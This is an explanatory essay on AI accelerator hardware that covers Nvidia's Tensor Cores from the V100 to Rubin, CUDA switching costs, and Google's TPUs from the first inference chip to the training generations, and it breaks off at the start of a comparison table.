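The V100 added 640 Tensor Cores, circuits that perform one operation on 4×4 matrices:

**D = A × B + C**

The top-left element of D, for example, is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₃b₃₁ + a₁₄b₄₁ + c₁₁, which takes four multiply-adds. D has 16 elements, so the whole operation takes 64 multiply-adds, and a Tensor Core completes 64 per clock cycle. A and B are in FP16. The core keeps each product at full precision and can add the products in FP32.

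The chip's 640 Tensor Cores each do 64 multiply-adds per cycle. At 1.53 billion cycles per second, and counting each multiply-add as two operations, they reach 125 trillion operations per second. The 5,120 ordinary FP32 units each do one multiply-add per cycle, which gives 15.7 trillion operations per second. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would take at least 8.8 milliseconds on the ordinary units and 1.1 milliseconds on the Tensor Cores. The ordinary units can process FP16 at twice their FP32 rate, so the number format accounts for a factor of two in this eightfold gap and the matrix circuit for the remaining factor of four.

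NVIDIA advertised a twelvefold gain for its Tensor Cores over the FP32 rate of the older P100. In its own measurements on large matrices, the gain was a little more than ninefold.

Like a systolic array, the Tensor Core saves energy by doing more arithmetic for each instruction and each number it reads. An ordinary instruction performs 32 multiply-adds, one for each thread in a warp. Slides from OLCF (2018), the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge, show the threads of a warp cooperating to multiply 16×16 matrices on Tensor Cores. Multiplying two such matrices takes 4,096 multiply-adds, the work of 128 ordinary instructions. Each 4×4 step uses every input number four times, compared with up to 256 times in the array of Google's first TPU. The Tensor Core therefore saves less energy on data movement, but its smaller size leaves fewer cells idle when matrices are small.

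Tensor Cores do not speed up a program that is limited by memory bandwidth. The V100 reads 900 gigabytes per second from memory, so a program must perform 17 operations per byte read to keep the FP32 units busy and 139 to keep the Tensor Cores busy. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector takes only one operation per byte, so it leaves both kinds of unit mostly idle.

With the V100, the GPU itself became specialised for matrix multiplication, the operation that matters most for neural networks. A program that can be written as large matrix multiplications runs at up to 125 trillion operations per second, while any other program reaches at most a quarter of that in FP16 and an eighth in FP32. Nvidia's white paper describes the design as "highly specialized for running deep learning workloads". Hooker's hardware lottery applies here too, since a new kind of network that can't be written as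 large matrix multiplications is limited to a quarter of the peak speed on the field's standard hardware, even if it also uses FP16.

Nvidia added neural-network hardware to the V100 without giving up its other customers. The chip also had 320 units for drawing textures and 2,560 for the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations. In a developer article, Nvidia described the extra area and power that the Tensor Cores needed as "modest". Nvidia later gave up some of this generality in the B300, released in 2025, and used the space for 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 performs about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with about 40 trillion for the version of the B200 in Nvidia's racks a year earlier.

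### From the A100 to Rubin

The table lists Nvidia's peak rates for ordinary (dense) matrices in each chip's narrowest floating-point format. The two prices are Epoch AI's figures for the time of release. Nvidia does not publish list prices for most of these chips.

| GPU | Year | Format | Peak rate (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
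| P100 | 2016 | FP16 | 21 | 0.7 | 300 | $5,700 |
| V100 | 2017 | FP16 | 125 | 0.9 | 300 | – |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | FP16, BF16 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | – |
| H100 | 2022 | FP8 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 700 | $34,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | FP4 | 9,000 | 8 | 1,000 | – |
| Rubin | 2026 | FP4 | 35,000 (training); 50,000 (inference) | 22 | – | – |

The choice of number format greatly affects such comparisons. The B200's peak is 72 times the V100's when the B200 uses FP4, but only 18 times as high at 16 bits. Epoch AI finds that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. The table's figures give a similar ratio, about 16, if the H100 uses FP8 and the P100 uses FP16, but only about 8 if both use 16-bit numbers.

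Each generation also moved work from general-purpose threads into fixed circuits. The A100 introduced TF32, a shortened form of FP32 that let existing FP32 programs use the Tensor Cores. It could also skip zeros when two of every four weights were zero. Nvidia has often advertised rates that assume this skipping, which are twice the rates for dense matrices. The H100 added circuits that copy blocks of a matrix into the multiprocessor, so threads no longer have to calculate the addresses. Its software and hardware together choose between FP8 and 16-bit numbers for each layer. Blackwell gave the Tensor Cores a separate memory for their results.

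From the V100 to Rubin, the peak training rate grew 280-fold, while memory bandwidth grew only 24-fold. Narrower number formats made up for part of the difference, because each weight now takes fewer bytes. By the roofline formula, a V100 needs batches of about 140 input vectors to reach its peak rate, and Rubin needs about 400.

### From a chip to a rack

By the time of the V100, Nvidia had little room to make its chips bigger. The V100 measured 815 square millimetres, and the machines that print chip patterns can expose only about 860 at a time. From Blackwell on, Nvidia has placed two large chips side by side and connected them to work as one GPU. Further growth had to come from linking GPUs to one another.

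The speed of these links determines how far developers can split a model. A model with 500 billion one-byte weights might read all of them for every token it generates. Eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second, so they would need 7.8 milliseconds per token, while 72 would need 0.9 milliseconds. But if the developer splits each layer across the chips, the chips have to combine partial results, perhaps 200 times per token in a model with 100 layers. With 256 users in a batch and 16,384 two-byte numbers for each, one exchange moves 8.4 megabytes. The 200 exchanges take about 2 milliseconds over a B200's links to its neighbours, which carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. They take 34 milliseconds over a typical network connection of 50 gigabytes per second, far more than the extra chips save.

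Nvidia introduced its own link, NVLink, with the P100. On the V100 it carried 300 gigabytes per second, compared with 32 for the standard connection inside a PC, according to Nvidia's data sheet. NVLink at first joined the eight GPUs of a single server. With Blackwell, Nvidia extended it to 72 GPUs in one cabinet, or rack. Electrical signals at these speeds travel only a metre or two through copper, so the GPUs have to be packed so closely that the rack needs liquid cooling. Developers can treat the rack almost as one very large GPU. Nvidia now designs the processors, links, power supply and cooling together.

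The current rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs. In July 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected reports that manufacturing problems would delay it (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the rack was in full production in late August, alongside inference hardware from Nvidia's deal with the start-up Groq.

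Sales then grew quickly. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter ending 25 October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That is about 19% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, close to the 20% given in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. On 1 December, Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck announced that shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month. That rate equals 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory a month, according to 박 (2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*).

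Nvidia also says that Vera Rubin generates ten times as many tokens as the Blackwell rack for the same electricity. The chip specifications alone do not explain this gain, because Rubin's peak rate is four to six times the B200's and its bandwidth less than three times, even before accounting for any increase in power use. The tenfold figure probably also depends on a favourable workload and improvements in the software and links.

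The next version, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027 with four chips per GPU and a rack that draws 600 kilowatts. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, mentions rumours that the larger racks would slip to 2028, which Huang did not address. Nvidia said in November that its plans were on schedule.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

Much of Nvidia's advantage over its rivals comes from its software. A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel, and CUDA comes with libraries of kernels that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for each generation of chips. The cuBLAS library multiplies matrices and has different kernels for different matrix sizes and number formats. The cuDNN library handles other common operations in neural networks, and NCCL moves data between GPUs.

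Most AI researchers use PyTorch, a Python framework in which a layer is a line such as `y = x @ W`, and never write a kernel themselves. PyTorch checks the data's device and format, then calls a suitable kernel. When the V100 came out, Nvidia updated cuBLAS and cuDNN to use the Tensor Cores and worked with framework developers to adopt the new versions. Users could then get much of the chip's speed by switching their models to FP16, without learning how a Tensor Core works.

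Tuned kernels matter because the same calculation can run at very different speeds on the same chip. In Nvidia's tests, programs on P100-generation chips lost 30% of their speed if they relied on the cache instead of managing the fast on-chip memory directly. The V100 reduced the loss to 7%, but more specialised chips have since made tuning harder again. FlashAttention-2, a widely used kernel for the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, reached only about a third of the H100's peak speed, and its developers had to redesign it around the chip's new circuits to double its speed. Since adapting a kernel to a newer Nvidia chip can take this much work, adapting it to another company's chip takes more.

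To move a large model from Nvidia's GPUs to another chip, developers need equivalents of its standard layers in the new chip's libraries, or a compiler that can generate them. They have to rewrite any custom kernels, because CUDA code refers directly to warps, blocks and on-chip memory that other chips arrange differently or lack. They also have to split the model again to suit the new chip's memory size and the layout of its links. Small differences in rounding can accumulate over a long training run, so developers need to compare results with the old system before they trust the new one. They then have to find out why some parts run slowly, often with less mature tools.

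Most of the cost of moving software off CUDA is fixed, however many chips a developer buys. At Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 per line, rewriting 100,000 lines costs about as much as 32 H100s. Kernel specialists cost more than that average, but even a $100 million rewrite would cost only 3% of the price of 100,000 H100s. CUDA is therefore most effective at keeping universities, start-ups and ordinary companies on Nvidia's chips. The largest AI developers can afford to support several kinds of chip, and Anthropic already runs its models on TPUs and Trainium as well as GPUs.

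CUDA's lead comes partly from the number of people who use it. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck counts more than 8,000 major CUDA applications and more than 10 million developers working on Nvidia GPUs (*英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, a Chinese transcript of his talk by Andy730). Many of those applications, such as simulations and image processing, do not affect whether a language model can run on non-Nvidia chips.

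PyTorch has gradually made neural networks less dependent on CUDA, because a model written in PyTorch does not have to specify the chip it runs on. Since 2023 its compiler has been able to generate many kernels itself, for AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's. TPUs were harder to use because Google built their software around its own frameworks, and PyTorch users needed an add-on that often required changes to their code.

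In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU as open-source software. *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？* (刘, 2026) reports that it runs PyTorch code, and models from the public library Hugging Face, on TPUs without rewriting. Google has also added TPU support to the main open-source programs for serving models. A company that uses a standard model with standard layers therefore avoids most of the first job in moving to TPUs, and much of the second if it has no kernels of its own.

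TorchTPU does not guarantee that the code runs fast. A custom CUDA kernel still needs a TPU counterpart, and a model whose dimensions suit a GPU may leave part of a TPU's much larger arrays idle. 刘 notes that OpenAI, which is reportedly considering TPUs, has advertised for compiler engineers to improve its models' performance on them. The company evidently expects to need specialists even with TorchTPU available.

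Sales figures don't yet show how much of CUDA's advantage remains. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia supplied more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and its data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. But TorchTPU appeared only in the last month of that period, and AI companies were short of chips throughout, so many would have bought Nvidia's GPUs even if switching had required no work.

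## Google's first TPU, built for inference

In 2013, four years before Nvidia put Tensor Cores into its GPUs, Google concluded that it needed its own chip for neural networks. The first TPU entered its data centres in 2015. It handled only inference, using 8-bit integers, and Google continued to buy GPUs for training. On Google's workloads, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as the Nvidia GPU the company was using. However, that GPU did not support 8-bit arithmetic, and by late 2016 Nvidia was selling one that did.

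### From spare capacity to a custom chip

According to Jouppi and colleagues' paper on the TPU, Google's engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006. They considered GPUs, custom chips and FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. But only a few of Google's programs could have used such hardware, and the data centres had enough idle capacity to run those programs at almost no extra cost.

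The 2013 projection was based on people using voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising their speech. According to the paper, Google's data centres would have had to double to meet the demand. The slides for a Hot Chips conference talk, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), give a higher figure of two to three times the whole fleet if Google used only CPUs. The slides use the term "success-disaster" for this situation, in which a product is so popular that its maker can't afford to run it. AIwire (2017) quotes Google's public account, which gives the lower figure.

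Google set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. The team started with FPGAs but abandoned them because they were slower than the GPUs of the time. Microsoft did deploy FPGAs in 2015, in its Catapult project. Each FPGA had 3,926 multiply-add units running at 200 MHz, so the TPU, with 65,536 units at 700 MHz, could do 58 times as many multiply-adds per second, though on numbers with fewer bits. Microsoft could reuse its FPGAs for other jobs, such as search and compression. But programmers had to write long programs in a circuit-design language to get the best performance from them, while TPU users wrote short ones in TensorFlow, Google's neural-network framework.

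Work on the TPU began in 2014, and the chip was running in data centres 15 months later. To save time, the team put it on a card that fits into a disk slot in an existing server. The server's CPU sends it instructions, so the TPU needs no circuits to fetch its own. The designers used ordinary DDR3 server memory and left out circuits for skipping zeros, as well as many energy-saving features. On one network, a TPU at 10% load drew 88% as much power as at full load, compared with 56% for an Intel CPU.

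### Inside the chip

The TPU's main component is a systolic array of 256 × 256 multiply-add units, which keeps weights in place while inputs flow through it. The TPU has 28 MiB of on-chip memory.

| Part | Size | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | 65,536 multiply-add units | One 256 × 256 tile of weights, plus the next tile |
| Unified Buffer | 24 MiB, on the chip | Inputs and outputs of each layer |
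| Accumulators | 4 MiB, on the chip | Running sums, 32 bits each |
| Weight memory | 8 GiB, off the chip | The weights of all the models in use |

The chip has about a dozen instructions, and five of them do most of the work. Consider a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 neurons, and a batch of 200 input vectors:

1. *Read Host Memory* copies the batch from the server into the Unified Buffer.
2. *Read Weights* fetches the weights from off-chip memory, one tile at a time. This layer has 64 tiles.
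3. *Matrix Multiply* sends the batch through the tile in the array, one vector per clock cycle, and adds the results to the accumulators. This takes 200 cycles per tile. Meanwhile, the next tile can start moving into place, which takes 256 cycles.
4. *Activate* applies the nonlinear function and puts the outputs in the Unified Buffer, where they become the inputs of the next layer.
5. After the last layer, *Write Host Memory* returns the results to the server.

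A single 12-byte Matrix Multiply instruction can therefore start 13 million multiply-adds. Because the TPU has so few instructions to manage, its control circuits occupy only 2% of the chip, while arithmetic takes 30% and data buffers 37%. In the Skylake CPU core described earlier, control takes 30% and arithmetic 21%. The TPU has no caches or branch predictors and never reorders instructions, because its software sets in advance where all the data goes. The chip is less than half the size of the Intel CPU in Google's comparison.

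The array's peak rate follows from its size and clock frequency, with each multiply-add counting as two operations:

**65,536 × 2 × 700 million per second ≈ 92 trillion operations per second**

This rate applies only to 8-bit numbers. The array runs at half speed if either the weights or the inputs have 16 bits, and at quarter speed if both do.

### The roofline of the TPU

The TPU's off-chip memory delivers only 34 gigabytes per second, a fifth of the bandwidth of the GPU it competed with. The array peaks at 45.9 trillion multiply-adds per second. To sustain that rate, it must perform about 1,350 multiply-adds (45.9 trillion / 34 billion) for each byte of weights it reads. For this ratio, Jouppi and colleagues count multiply-adds instead of single operations, and only the weights because the inputs stay on the chip.

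A calculation from the tiles gives the same result. A tile has 65,536 one-byte weights and takes 1.9 microseconds to arrive from memory, which is about 1,350 clock cycles. The array uses the tile for one cycle per input vector, so it needs a batch of at least 1,350 vectors to stay busy until the next tile arrives.

MLP0, one of Google's most heavily used networks, ran in batches of 200. The array could therefore work for at most 200 of every 1,350 cycles, or 15% of the time, so memory limited MLP0 to 13.6 trillion operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion, which is 90% of that limit and 13% of the chip's peak.

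The paper reports the same measurement for six networks that together represent 95% of the TPU's workload. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step and carries information from each step to the next. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. The ceilings in the table come from the roofline formula.

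| Network | Share of TPUs | Multiply-adds per byte of weights | Ceiling (trillion operations/s) | Measured (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 61% (both MLPs) | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 29% (both LSTMs) | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 5% (both CNNs) | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

CNN0 nearly reaches the chip's peak with a batch of only 8 because it uses each weight at 361 positions. One of the two CNNs is from the Go program AlphaGo, and it is probably CNN0, since a Go board has 361 points.

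LSTM1 and CNN1 fall well short of their ceilings. LSTM1 has 600 × 600 matrices, each of which needs a 3 × 3 grid of tiles. Those tiles have room for 768 × 768 weights, so about 39% of what the chip loads is padding. If all of LSTM1's matrices were this size, its real ceiling would be about 4 trillion operations per second. Some of CNN1's layers fill only about half the array, and others use each weight just 32 times.

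The TPU averaged 23% of its peak performance across the six networks. In 2014 some of its designers expected batches large enough to reach the peak, and they sized the Unified Buffer for batches of up to 2,048. But for most services that adopted the TPU, fast responses mattered more than large batches. The developers of LSTM1 said in 2014 that they needed results within 10 milliseconds, then cut the limit to 7 when they moved the network to the TPU.

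### Google's comparison with a CPU and a GPU

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips Google was using in the same data centres, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. A K80 card holds two GPU chips, and the figures here are for one.

| | Haswell | K80 | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate (trillion operations/s) | 1.3 (floating point), 2.6 (8-bit) | 2.8 (32-bit) | 92 (8-bit) |
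| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Rated power (watts) | 145 | 150 | 75 |
| Manufacturing process (nm) | 22 | 28 | 28 |

The researchers also applied the response-time limits of the real services. For MLP0, 99% of requests had to finish within about 7 milliseconds, including CPU time on the server. The table shows how this limited the batch size.

| Chip | Batch | 99% of requests finish within (ms) | Inferences per second |
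|---|---|---|---|
| Haswell | 16 | 7.2 | 5,482 |
| Haswell | 64 | 21.3 | 13,194 |
| K80 | 16 | 6.7 | 13,461 |
| K80 | 64 | 8.3 | 36,465 |
| TPU | 200 | 7.0 | 225,000 |
| TPU | 250 | 10.0 | 280,000 |

The limit reduced the TPU's throughput to a fifth below its maximum and that of the other two chips to about 60% below theirs. The paper attributes the difference to the TPU's simplicity. Caches, multithreading and similar features raise a chip's average speed but make the time each request takes less predictable.

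The size of the TPU's lead on MLP0 depends heavily on the latency limit. The TPU was 16.7 times as fast as the K80 at 7 milliseconds, but would have been only 7.7 times as fast at 10 milliseconds, because the K80 could then have used its larger batch. The 7-millisecond comparison may also slightly understate the K80's speed, because Google reported only batches of 16 and 64 for it, and a batch size between the two might have met the limit.

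The speed-ups varied widely across the six networks:

| Network | K80 vs Haswell | TPU vs Haswell | TPU vs K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Weighted mean | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The TPU was no faster than the K80 on LSTM1. It was 60 times as fast on MLP1, largely because the K80 ran that network at a third of the CPU's speed. The mean weights each network by its share of the TPUs in use, so an average TPU did the work of about 29 Haswell chips. Google Cloud based its April 2017 headline on these means, saying that the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as contemporary GPUs and CPUs.

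Google Cloud also reported 30 to 80 times the performance per watt, a figure that excludes the host server's power. A server with two Haswell chips is rated at 504 watts, and adding four TPUs raises that to 861. The four TPUs do the work of about 117 Haswell chips (4 × 29.2) and add 357 watts, so they do 0.33 chips' worth of work per watt. The CPU server does 2/504, or about 0.004, which makes the TPUs about 83 times as efficient. By the same calculation, they are 29 times as efficient as the K80. Including the host's power reduces these figures to 34 times for Haswell and 16 times for the K80.

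Google did not publish the TPU's cost. Its paper on the chip uses performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar, because power correlates with total cost of ownership. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the TPU met Google's goal of ten times the cost-performance of GPUs.

Jouppi and colleagues also modelled designs they could have built with more than 15 months. A 50% faster clock made almost no difference to performance, and a 512 × 512 array made the chip slightly slower. The larger array needs four tiles for LSTM1's 600 × 600 matrix instead of nine. But each tile has four times as many weights to load, so the total time rises from 18 to 32 microseconds.

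Faster memory helped far more in the model. With the K80's GDDR5 graphics memory, the TPU would have read about 180 gigabytes per second and needed only 250 multiply-adds per byte to reach its peak. Its weighted mean speed rose 3.9-fold, or 3.2-fold including communication with the host, while each chip used about 10 more watts. Its lead over the K80 in performance per watt grew from 29 to 68 times. The model had matched the real chip's cycle counts to within about 8% on average, so the estimate is fairly credible. It also suggests that, because of the rushed schedule, the TPU ran at only about a third of the speed it could have reached.

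### Nvidia's reply and the choice of rival

The main objection to Google's comparison was that the K80 was out of date by 2017. Nvidia's Ian Buck told The Next Platform (*Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*) that Nvidia had designed the K80's architecture in 2009 for scientific computing, before the first deep-learning research on GPUs. The Stanford experiments with CUDA also date from 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Details Tensor Chip Powers* (2017) objected that Google had compared an 8-bit chip with higher-precision rivals that were poorly suited to inference.

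Nvidia's newer P40, which went on sale in October 2016, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts. The Register's *Revealed* (2017) cites a calculation by Justin Johnson, then a PhD student at Stanford. Using the rated figures, he found that the TPU was 1.9 times as fast as the P40 and 6.5 times as energy-efficient, a much smaller lead than it had over the K80.

Nvidia argued that its P40 was faster than the TPU. In a blog post on 10 April 2017, Jensen Huang wrote that the P40 ran inference 26 times as fast as the K80. Google had put the TPU at 13 times the K80's speed, which would make the P40 twice as fast as the TPU (Tyson, 2017, *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison*).

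This comparison appears to mix different workloads. Nvidia tested the P40 on GoogLeNet, an image-recognition CNN, with a 10-millisecond limit. The figure of 13 matches the geometric mean of Google's results on all six networks, 13.2. On the two CNNs, the TPU was 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80, about the same as Nvidia's result for the P40. The P40 could not have beaten the TPU on CNN0, because the TPU's measured 86 trillion operations per second is well above the P40's peak.

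The P40 had a better chance against the TPU on the MLPs and LSTMs, which made up 90% of Google's workload. NVIDIA's *New Pascal GPUs Accelerate Inference in the Data Center* gives its memory bandwidth as 346 gigabytes per second, ten times the TPU's. The P40 therefore needs only 68 multiply-adds per byte of weights to reach its peak. With batches of 200, its ceiling on MLP0 would be the full 47 trillion operations per second, compared with 13.6 trillion for the TPU. With batches of 16, the largest the K80 could manage in Google's test, the P40's ceiling would be 11 trillion, slightly less than the TPU achieved. Which chip was faster on these networks therefore depends on how large a batch the P40 could process within 7 milliseconds, and neither company published that figure. The TPU would probably still have been more energy-efficient, because the P40 would have had to sustain about 87% of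 its peak to match the TPU's performance per watt on MLP0.

Jouppi and colleagues at Google anticipated this objection in the conference version of their paper. The P40 did not exist in early 2015, when the TPU entered service. It also lacks error correction for its internal memory, so Google could not deploy it for its real services. The researchers add that a newer GPU should be compared with a newer TPU, such as the one with GDDR5 memory.

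Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* that cloud companies take a long time to deploy new GPUs. Nvidia announced the K80 in November 2014, but Amazon took 22 months to offer it to cloud customers and Microsoft took 25. The K80 and the TPU belong to the same 28-nanometre manufacturing generation.

The K80 is the right comparison for judging Google's decision, because Google could have bought it instead. For a company considering its own chip in 2017, the right comparison was the P40, which made the case for a custom chip much weaker. Buck told The Next Platform that a given amount of performance should cost far less on a GPU than on a TPU. Nobody outside Google could check this without knowing the company's costs. The Next Platform put the P40's street price at about $4,700, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference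 GPU Against Google’s TPU* gave a price of more than $5,000.

Tom's Hardware expected Google to prefer the TPU to the P40 even at a similar price, because the TPU uses less power. The electricity savings alone would have been small, about $150 a year for the P40's extra 175 watts at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Lower power also saves on cooling and electrical equipment, but the cost of designing and making the TPU probably mattered more.

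Huang listed data centres' need for accelerators as a point on which Google and Nvidia agreed, in a passage reproduced in *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims* (De Maesschalck, 2017).

### How much came from 8-bit arithmetic

*A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* gives five reasons for the TPU's lead over the K80: a single processor instead of 13, one large two-dimensional array, systolic data flow, 8-bit integers, and the omission of features that neural networks don't use. It does not quantify how much each contributed, but other published figures allow a rough estimate for the 8-bit integers.

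Google's engineers rewrote one network to use the Haswell CPU's 8-bit instructions, and it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the other networks had gained as much, the TPU's lead over Haswell would have fallen from 83 times to 24 in performance per watt, and from 29 times to about 8 in speed.

The K80 could not do 8-bit arithmetic. The P40, a GPU that can, performs 47 trillion operations per second with 8-bit integers, four times its 11.8 trillion in 32-bit floating point. Weights stored in 8 bits instead of 32 also load from memory four times as fast, so networks limited by memory could gain as much. The TPU would have been only about 4 times as fast as a K80 with 8-bit arithmetic, with about 7 times the performance per watt. These are low estimates of the TPU's lead, because they assume that the K80 would have gained the full factor of four within the response-time limits.

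Nvidia's own improvement supports the same conclusion. The P40 was 26 times faster than the K80. 8-bit arithmetic can account for a factor of 4 and a higher 32-bit rate for a factor of 4.2, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for better software and higher utilisation.

Like the TPU, Nvidia's smaller P4 uses 8-bit integers and is rated at 75 watts, but its peak is 21.8 trillion operations per second, less than a quarter of the TPU's. The P4 also benefited from 16-nanometre manufacturing, which roughly doubled performance per watt, according to Tom's Hardware. After adjusting for that, the TPU's design accounts for a factor of about 8 in peak performance per watt. The same calculation for the P40 gives a factor of 13. Peak rates overstate the TPU's performance because its slow memory kept most networks far below them, but the results are broadly consistent with the factor of 7 from the K80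 comparison.

On these estimates, 8-bit arithmetic made the TPU about 4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and the rest of the design contributed a factor of roughly 7 or more. These effects are hard to separate completely because the 8-bit format made the large array possible. A 16-bit floating-point multiplier can be six times as large, so only about 11,000 would have fit in the space of the TPU's 65,536 8-bit multipliers. That is still more than four times the K80's 2,496 multiply-add units, on a chip little more than half the size.

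## Google's training TPUs, from the second generation to the eighth

Google revealed its first TPU, which was built only for inference, in May 2016. By then its engineers were well into designing a training chip, TPU v2, which they deployed a year later. It was also the first TPU meant to work in large groups, and Google joined 256 of them into a single machine called a pod. Every training TPU since then has kept the same basic design, while the peak computing rate of a pod has risen 3,600-fold.

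### What training adds

Training takes about three times as many operations per example as inference because the backward pass adds two matrix multiplications per layer. One computes the error signal for the preceding layer, and the other computes the gradients, which show how much each weight contributed to the error.

Training also needs far more memory than inference. A network with a billion weights takes up 1 gigabyte for inference if the weights are stored as 8-bit integers. A common training setup uses 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that help set the size of each change to the weight. The same network takes up 16 gigabytes in training, and the chip also has to keep every layer's outputs until the backward pass reaches them.

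A service that runs a trained model can send separate requests to separate chips. In training, many chips work on the same model, each processing its own share of the examples, and they have to combine their gradients after every step. Researchers also keep changing their models and training methods, so a training chip has to handle operations its designers did not plan for.

### Inside TPU v2

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) describes a chip with two large processors. Google calls them TensorCores, but each is a complete processor, far larger than an Nvidia Tensor Core. Google chose two because a single bigger processor would have needed long wires, which delay signals, and many small ones would have left programmers to coordinate them.

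Each processor has a 128 × 128 systolic array for matrices, a vector unit for everything else and 16 MiB of on-chip memory. It computes a layer as follows:

1. A copying circuit moves a block of inputs and weights from HBM into the on-chip memory and sets a flag when it finishes.
2. The program waits for the flag, then sends the block through the systolic array.
3. The vector unit applies the nonlinear function to the results, 1,024 numbers per clock cycle.
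4. The copying circuit returns the results to HBM if the on-chip memory has no room for them. Meanwhile, it can also fetch the next block.

The chip has no caches for this data. Google's compiler, XLA, plans every transfer before the program starts, and each 322-bit instruction controls several units at once. XLA also merges successive operations so that intermediate results don't have to go back to HBM. The vector unit is programmable, so it can run new nonlinear functions and the normalisation steps between layers.

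The two arrays have 32,768 multiply-add units, half as many as the first TPU, and reach 46 trillion operations per second. That is half the first TPU's peak, but in 16-bit floating point instead of 8-bit integers. HBM supplies 700 gigabytes per second, about 20 times the first TPU's bandwidth. By the roofline formula, TPU v2 reaches its peak with batches of about 66 input vectors, whereas the first TPU needed 1,350.

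### BF16 in hardware

TPU v2 was the first chip to do arithmetic in BF16, which Google's software already used to save space. According to Jouppi and colleagues, it was also the first neural-network accelerator to depart from the IEEE floating-point standard. Standard formats have more fraction bits than exponent bits, but Google had found that neural networks need range more than precision.

Suppose a gradient is 10⁻⁸. The smallest positive number in FP16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so FP16 rounds the gradient to zero and the weight doesn't change. FP16 users avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by the same factor afterwards, but too large a factor pushes other values past FP16's maximum of 65,504. BF16 can represent numbers down to about 10⁻³⁸, so it rarely needs this step.

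BF16's drawback is coarse rounding. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1. The array therefore adds up its products in FP32. A BF16 multiplier also takes up about half as much area as an FP16 multiplier, because its shorter fraction leaves it 8 significant bits to handle instead of 11.

Nvidia added BF16 to its A100 in 2020. The later FP8 and FP4 formats also have more exponent bits than fraction bits.

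### Joining 256 chips in a torus

Each TPU v2 has a built-in router and four links, which carry 62 gigabytes per second in each direction. The links connect the chips in a 16 × 16 torus, a grid whose edges wrap around so that the last chip in a row is also a neighbour of the first. Every row and column forms a ring, which is a convenient layout for adding up gradients.

In a ring of four chips, for example, each chip starts with its own gradients for the whole model and divides them into four parts:

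1. Each chip sends one part to its right-hand neighbour, which adds its own gradients for that part and passes on the sum in the next step.
2. After three steps, each chip holds the complete sum for one part.
3. The chips pass these complete sums around the ring, and after three more steps every chip has all four.

In a ring of four chips, each chip sends six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of its gradients. With n chips, this multiple is 2(n − 1)/n, which is always less than 2. Developers can therefore add chips without overloading the links, although the extra steps add delay. The pod needs no separate switches because the routers are on the TPUs.

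### Five generations

The table uses the 2026 paper's figures for Google's training chips. Ironwood is the seventh generation. The table leaves out the sixth, Trillium, because Google aimed it mainly at inference.

| Chip | Year | Peak rate in BF16 (trillion operations/s) | Peak rate in 8-bit floating point (trillion operations/s) | HBM (GiB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips per pod | Peak performance per watt (TPU v2 = 1) |
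|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
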